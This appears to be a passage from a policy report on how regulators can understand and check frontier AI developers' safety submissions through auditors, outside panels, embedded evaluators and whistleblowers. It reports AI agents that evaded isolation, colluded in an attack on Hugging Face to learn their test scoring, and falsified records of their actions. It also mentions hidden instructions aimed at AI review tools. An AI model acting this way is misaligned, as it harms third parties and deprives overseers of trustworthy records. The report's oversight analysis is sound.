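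The official still has to recognise the broken step. In their 2026 paper on understanding, Barrett and colleagues propose that anyone who accepts a safety case show that they have understood it by writing a personal statement claiming to understand enough to make the decision. The statement covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the consequences of a wrong decision, and the reasons for choosing this decision over the alternatives. On each subject, the person should be able to follow the reasoning, explain it in their own words, predict how the case would change if a piece of evidence turned out to be weaker, challenge the case, and say how they would revise it.

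Officials can use this method without being engineers. An official may say that they cannot reconstruct part of the argument but trust the people who can, provided they give good grounds for that trust. They must also list what they do not understand and say whether the decision depends on it. An official who needs only the result of a test may not have to know how the test works internally. But if the whole argument rests on an assumption the official doesn't understand, they should get help or postpone the decision.

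Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an invented robotics company that wanted to use a coding agent built on Gemini 2.5. Four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy worked on it for 12 weeks, some playing domain experts and others the decision-maker. They started with Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming and found problems they could not fix. They narrowed the proposal from general use of the agent to use by the product development team, and finally changed the company's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for better controls and more evidence.

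The team also compared its safety argument with official British guidance on employees who turn against their organisation, and found that the argument had not considered whether the AI might influence human staff or help one of them do harm. When team members wrote their personal statements, they had to admit gaps in their own understanding, even though they had helped build the case. An official with a few weeks to read a developer's finished case will probably understand less than they did.

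Barrett and colleagues conclude that a good safety case is "necessary but not sufficient" as evidence of understanding. Their trial is a weak basis for a general conclusion, because the company was fictional and they were testing their own method. They also designed tests of the decision-maker's understanding, but nobody took them. The trial therefore shows how an agency might check whether its officials understand a case, but it did not measure how many officials accept cases they do not understand.

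The researchers leave open how far decision-makers can rely on other people's understanding. In a company, the chief executive may trust the technology chief, who trusts the head of research, who trusts the safety engineers. A regulator would have a similar chain, from the commissioner who signs the decision to the person who examined the tests. If nobody in the agency understands the tests, the agency is relying on the developer's word.

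Safety cases may be harder to evaluate when the possible harm is greater. Barrett and colleagues also tried their method on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of advanced AI. They found that the argument relied more on theory and indirect evidence than the robotics case did, because it concerned a general type of system instead of a particular product. An official can ask to see a measurement, but needs much deeper knowledge to judge whether a theory fits a system that does not yet exist.

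### AI tools for reading submissions

An AI tool could help a regulator handle the volume of submissions. It could summarise a long report, compare it with the previous version, list the claims that lack evidence or find contradictions between two documents. The automated scoring of developers' published documents showed that cost is unlikely to be an obstacle, but checking whether information is present is the easiest part of reading a submission.

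Suppose officials use a tool to look for misleading claims in a set of submissions that contains 1,000 claims, ten of them misleading. The tool catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound claims. Officials would then have to examine about 59 claims instead of 1,000, but only nine of the 59 would be misleading, and someone would need the skill to pick them out. The tool would also have missed one misleading claim, and officials would have no reason to look for it.

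A tool can also test for something other than what the official meant to check. Shen and colleagues give an example from copyright law, where an American court allowed the owners of some works to inspect a developer's training data. An inspector without technical training might search the data only for exact phrases from a book. The search would miss paraphrased, translated or mistyped passages, so the inspector might find no matches and conclude that the developer had not used the book. More capable AI tools could also search for similar meanings, but the inspector would still have to decide how similar a passage must be to count as a match.

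The best AI tool available to an agency for reviewing a developer's report may run on that developer's own model. A company could also learn which phrases the tool flags and avoid them, or hide instructions in a document telling the tool to give a favourable summary. Using tools from several suppliers and keeping the prompts secret would help, but the agency would need technical staff to set up these precautions and test whether they work.

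Officials could also come to depend on the summaries. If a developer uses AI to write its safety case and the agency uses AI to assess it, both sides may approve an argument that nobody has thought through. Barrett and colleagues suggest two exercises that could guard against this. In one, the decision-maker defends the safety case without automated help. In the other, they look for the flaws in a plausible machine-generated argument.

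## Can outside experts read the submissions instead?

An agency that lacks the staff to read a submission, and does not trust software to read it alone, could turn to auditors, academics, independent testers, journalists and rival companies. These groups include many of the people who understand AI models best. But each sees a different share of what the developer knows, and some depend on the developer for fees or access.

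### Auditors whom the developer pays

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in 2026. It borrows much of its wording from California's SB 53 but adds a yearly independent audit, which California had removed from its own bill. Neither California nor New York requires such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

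From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire a third-party auditor every year to check its compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports and public statements about risk. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of advanced models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not link the fee to the result. However, the developer still chooses the auditor, and one that wants to be rehired the next year has a reason to be lenient.

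The auditor may see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These conditions matter little for a fifty-page safety framework, but they could be a serious obstacle if the evidence consists of thousands of test transcripts, because the auditor would need to search them with its own software.

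The audit mainly checks whether the developer did what it promised. A company that promises 20 break-in attempts before each release and makes them will pass, even if the model refused most of the requests. The audit also covers the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, so a thorough auditor might question the company's claim that the risk is low. But the law only requires the audit report to cover compliance, internal controls and the auditor's methods, not tests of the model.

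The state sees less than the auditor does. The developer publishes a redacted audit report and sends the same version to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. Yet the law exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain one occasionally. Developers may redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and passages about a model's most dangerous abilities could easily fall under the last three.

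Illinois requires every large developer to pay the state's emergency management agency a share of the cost of administering the law. The agency could therefore use the industry's money to hire engineers to read the submissions, although the law does not require it to.

### Who checks the auditors?

California regulates AI auditors but does not require the largest developers to use them. Two laws on AI auditors received final approval in September 2026. The first creates a public register of auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits it covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public can report misconduct by registered auditors. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version of the bill extended this ban for 12 months after the audit, but the official summary of the final law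 does not mention the extension.

A generalist can run this register much as California's privacy agency runs its register of data brokers. The register will show who the auditors are and how to complain about them, but not whether they are good, because bad auditors can register too.

The other law, SB 813, does deal with competence. By January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must submit their qualifications and their proposed benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider whether each applicant has enough technical staff and decide when to suspend or drop an auditor that falls short.

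Somebody at the agency will therefore have to judge whether a proposed benchmark would reveal a dangerous ability. The law requires working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and the agency can also consult academics and auditors. Their advice should help a good deal when they disagree, since the agency will at least hear both arguments. It will help less if the engineers all favour a test that all their employers' models can pass.

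An earlier version of SB 813 would have given the state more expertise of its own. Amendments on 24 August removed a proposed California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, along with instructions for the state to develop minimum and advanced safety standards. The software trade group BSA welcomed the change but still considered a state framework for these auditors premature. As with SB 1047, California dropped a specialist body late in the process and gave a smaller version of its work to an ordinary department. The final law also lets developers release models without hiring an auditor.

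Brundage and colleagues propose a fuller system. They agree that public transparency is not enough, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expert judgment to interpret. Private auditors with deep access to a company's systems would examine those details and publish conclusions that others could rely on. The proposal is partly meant to avoid depending entirely on governments for technical expertise. Many of the group work for organisations that test or audit models, and they acknowledge what the system cannot yet do.

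One proposed framework for auditing AI developers defines four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. An auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. The framework recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Even a very good audit today would therefore rely partly on the developer's word.

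Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, as the company changes the model or the software around it. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. If they are right, the yearly audits Illinois requires could be misleading for most of the year.

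To keep auditors honest, the proposal calls for waiting periods between jobs in auditing and industry, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. It also calls for an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after scandals at Enron and other companies. The board employs experienced accountants to inspect the work of accounting firms. An equivalent for AI would need experienced model testers, but far fewer than an agency that read every submission, because it could check a sample of each auditor's work.

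### The EU's scientific panel

The AI Act gives the EU a group of outside readers whom developers neither choose nor pay. The Commission selects a scientific panel of 60 experts, who must be independent of any AI provider. They advise the AI Office on matters such as how to evaluate models and which ones pose systemic risk. National authorities can also consult the panel but may have to pay a fee.

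Article 90 allows the panel to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission can then question the developer or evaluate the model, but does not have to.

Alerts are a good example of outside experts doing the reading for generalists. An alert is probably the easiest technical document an official at the AI Office will have to read, because its writers have no model to sell and are trying to explain a danger. A developer's report on the same model might mention the danger only in a table.

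The panel would have difficulty getting the information because it cannot demand documents from a developer. It can ask the Commission to send a request for information on its behalf, but it has to show that the information is necessary for its work. Panel members can test released models themselves, as academics already do, and may well find problems that a developer missed. They are much less likely to notice a problem with a model that a company uses only internally, such as the one behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face.

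The panel has 60 experts, compared with 38 people in the AI Office's safety team, but the experts have other jobs. If each gave 20 days a year, the panel would provide 1,200 days of work, about as much as five or six full-time employees. The outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming argument took nearly 80 days of work, so the panel could manage about 15 such reviews a year if it did nothing else. The absence of a warning from the panel would therefore be poor evidence that a model is safe.

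### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside the company can see things that no written submission contains. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving independent evaluators roughly the access that an employee has to internal systems, staff and documents, usually in the developer's own offices. Regulators already send inspectors on site in banking, nuclear power and meat production, though these inspectors generally work for the state or with its authority.

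METR carried out the first such assessment of an AI developer in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. Anthropic could not have disclosed these even in an honest submission. But an official without the tester's skills would have learned little in the same three weeks.

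After the summer's incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on a continuing basis. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised to give independent evaluators similar access, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. These promises are not legally binding, and the UK's AI Security Institute has already found that a company can leave out a tester it used to invite.

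Charnock and colleagues want assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Evaluators would see anything they asked for unless the company gave a specific reason for refusing. The company could redact sensitive information but not findings it merely disliked, and the evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions.

Under these terms a government might still learn of a problem late. Serious concerns would go first to a senior employee, then to the company's board or a similar oversight body. The paper suggests that evaluators should eventually take particularly serious cases to a government body, but only where other mechanisms have failed. Until then, officials would have to rely on the quarterly reports, which would be easier to trust than the developer's own but would still take some skill to interpret.

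### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what outsiders can learn with unusually good access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI, which they describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which the investigators valued at about $400,000. That is nearly two-thirds of what California requested to run its incident and risk reporting channels for a year.

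OpenAI set the period under review, from 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI had proposed one of them, on whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour.

The first visit lasted two days at the end of July. For that visit and the next, the investigators had about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They reported that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back in mid-August to study a broader one. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent each other, and interviews with nine OpenAI researchers.

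A generalist could have received the same 285 transcripts without realising how much they left out. The investigators also tested the final set by picking 100 messages at random and trying to find the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages, although parts of many transcripts were missing.

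They concluded that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated with each other, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test would score them. Most were copies of an internal research model, and about 5 per cent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. An official can understand these findings without technical training but could hardly have reached them from OpenAI's files.

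The investigators could not question the research model, because OpenAI had shut it down, and they had no direct access to the company's infrastructure. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions. The investigators found no large-scale falsification but could not rule it out. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and they did not assess OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes. The AI Office, which asked OpenAI in November how it had changed its safety practices, will have to assess the fixes some other way.

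The amount of material was also a problem. A transcript of a million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) is roughly 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take one person about 36 years of full-time work, and many of the real ones were longer. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, which produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the humans sometimes took a while to notice.

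Those AI agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. An agency that reviewed submissions with the developer's own model would run the same risk.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms. It allowed 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They stood by their findings, but admitted they had worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and said this had affected some drafting decisions. An inspector with a legal right of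 entry would have had less reason to worry about this.

A more complete investigation would have taken much longer. METR thinks tracing misbehaviour to its causes could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Journalists, rivals and campaigners

Outsiders read public filings at no cost to the government. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex came from comparing OpenAI's published framework with its published safety report, and the European Commission learned of some AI incidents from the press. Illinois requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, so campaign groups can compare the companies' claims automatically.

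These readers depend on what companies publish or employees leak. They also choose what to read for their own reasons. A newspaper is more likely to investigate a famous company than an obscure one, and a campaign group will look hardest at the risks it campaigns about. Rival developers have the most technical skill, but an agency that receives a tip from one has to work out whether the rival has found a real danger or wants to delay a competitor's product.

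Members of the public who find a violation usually cannot enforce the law themselves. Illinois and New York expressly rule out private lawsuits under their laws, and California leaves civil penalties to the Attorney General, according to Wilson Sonsini. People who find a violation must therefore take their complaint to a government office, where somebody has to decide whether it is right. Even so, assessing one well-argued complaint takes less time than searching every filing for problems.

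### How secrecy limits the readers

The most useful submissions are usually confidential. Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential information. Authorities may ask only for data they strictly need, must keep it secure, and must delete it when they no longer need it. In California, SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risk and employees' reports from public-records requests, so journalists and academics cannot obtain them that way. The state may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Illinois has similar exemptions, which also cover auditors' working papers that reach the state.

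The table below shows how far each reader can get beyond the published documents.

| Reader | Confidential submissions to government | The developer's internal records |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists, rivals and campaigners | No | Only through leaks or lawsuits |
| EU scientific panel | Only if the Commission shares them | No direct access |
| Auditor in Illinois | Yes, if the audit requires them | Yes, under the developer's security rules |
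| Embedded evaluator | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees |
| The agency's own staff | Yes | If the law lets the agency demand them |

Confidentiality rules encourage developers to be candid and keep details that could help attackers out of public view, but they also exclude most of the people who could interpret the submissions. Many of the most qualified readers work for other AI developers, and companies want to keep their secrets from competitors.

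This makes in-house readers more necessary, especially in California. Unless the state hires a consultant or shares a developer's quarterly summary with another government, its own officials are the only people outside the company who could notice a worrying sentence in the summary.

People outside the civil service can read confidential submissions if they are bound to secrecy. Article 78 binds the Commission's outside experts as well as its employees, and METR's investigators saw some of OpenAI's most sensitive records under an agreement. But such agreements take time to negotiate, and each needs an official who can decide what the contractor has to see. An agency with a few cleared specialists on staff can start reading the day a submission arrives.

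### Employees who speak up

Whistleblowers can fill some of the gaps that confidentiality leaves, because they already know what is in the company's files. They are most useful for exposing deliberate omissions, such as a second test with a worse result that the developer left out of its report to the regulator.

If 30 employees know about a hidden result and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 45 per cent. That is just below the 50 per cent detection rate at which hiding evidence stopped being worthwhile in the earlier example of a developer weighing a fine. If only five people know, the chance falls to about 10 per cent, so a company that wants to hide something can tell fewer people. Fear would also discourage all of them at once, which is why the law's protections matter.

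Illinois protects the same kinds of safety staff as California. Large developers there must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports every quarter with all directors except any the employee has accused. Employees can also use the Attorney General's hotline. Wilson Sonsini notes that California's protected employees can sue if their employer retaliates. Davis Wright Tremaine finds no whistleblower provisions in New York's law.

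Illinois, like California, leaves contractors out of its whistleblower protections. The EU's whistleblower directive covers people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, and the AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the Act. An outside tester who discovers that a developer has misrepresented a result is therefore more likely to be protected in the EU than in California.

Whistleblowers cannot report what nobody at the company has noticed, and Virkkunen complained that developers sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. An employee's report may also be mistaken or describe a technical disagreement in which the company has the better argument. An official who receives an engineer's memo claiming that a monitoring system misses a certain kind of sabotage has to decide whether to investigate, and the memo is as technical as a model report, even if it is much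 shorter.

### The intelligent customer

Under British nuclear safety regulation, the operator of a nuclear site may hire contractors but must remain an "intelligent customer" for their work. It must know what it needs and why, specify and supervise the work, and review the results with enough technical understanding to reject them if necessary.

The principle came partly from experience. In 1998 British safety and environmental regulators audited Dounreay, a nuclear site in the north of Scotland. They found that the operator had relied so heavily on contractors that its own technical and management base had become too weak to control the work properly, even though it could still buy expertise.

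The British rule applies to companies that run dangerous sites, but a government agency that hires an auditor is in much the same position, because it remains responsible for a decision it cannot make alone. Its staff need to know enough to ask for the right thing and to notice when they have not received it. They do not need to match the contractor's skills, just as a hospital manager can commission a new scanner without being able to build one.

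Suppose the AI Office doubts the report of 20 failed break-ins and hires a laboratory to "verify the result". The laboratory repeats the test under the same conditions, with the same time limit and no hacking tools, and the model again fails 20 times. The laboratory has fulfilled its contract, but the office has learned nothing new. An intelligent customer would have specified the tools, the time allowed and a version of the model that does not refuse. It would also have asked for the transcripts and noticed if the laboratory counted a stolen password as a failure.

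The agency also has to recognise when it needs help, which New York City's enforcers failed to do when they reviewed bias audits without consulting the city's technology office.

### Licensed private regulators

The most ambitious plan for using outside experts would have them do much of the regulating as well as the reading. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argue that legislatures and regulators lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into technical rules. They also reject self-regulation, because it does not hold companies accountable to the public. They propose that the government decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, and the regulators would compete to find the most effective and least burdensome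 methods.

This would deal with several of the problems agencies face. Private regulators could pay engineers market salaries, change their methods without waiting for new legislation, and read confidential material under contract. The government would supervise fewer organisations, perhaps five regulators instead of thirty developers. It could judge them by results without needing to understand every test they used.

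Judging by results works well when failures are common enough to count. If the government licensed private regulators for delivery robots, an official who knew basic statistics could compare the number of accidents among each regulator's clients, and the government could withdraw the worst regulator's licence.

Catastrophic risks from AI do not provide such a record. Suppose the clients of a strict private regulator together have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and those of a lax one have a 1 per cent chance. After ten years, the strict regulator has a 99 per cent chance of a clean record, and the lax one has a 90 per cent chance. The government would probably see no difference between them, although the lax one allows ten times as much risk. To tell them apart, officials would have to examine how each regulator tests models, which requires people who can recognise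 a good test. They could also count lesser incidents and near misses, but a lax regulator may detect fewer of them and so appear safer.

Competition makes this supervision more important, because companies have a reason to choose the most lenient licensed regulator. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive to be lenient before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate the banks' own mortgage securities, and many that received top ratings later failed. American financial regulators had officially recognised the leading agencies, but this did not keep the ratings accurate.

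California considered something close to licensed private regulators in an early version of SB 813. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, state-designated private bodies would have certified that developers were exercising heightened care, and withdrawn certification from models that failed to meet their requirements. Each applicant would have submitted a plan and assessed its own independence from the industry. The Attorney General could not have modified the plans, so an office without technical staff would have had to recognise a weak plan before rejecting it. The final law dropped the certification of developers, but the Government Operations Agency must still decide which auditors are good enough to designate.
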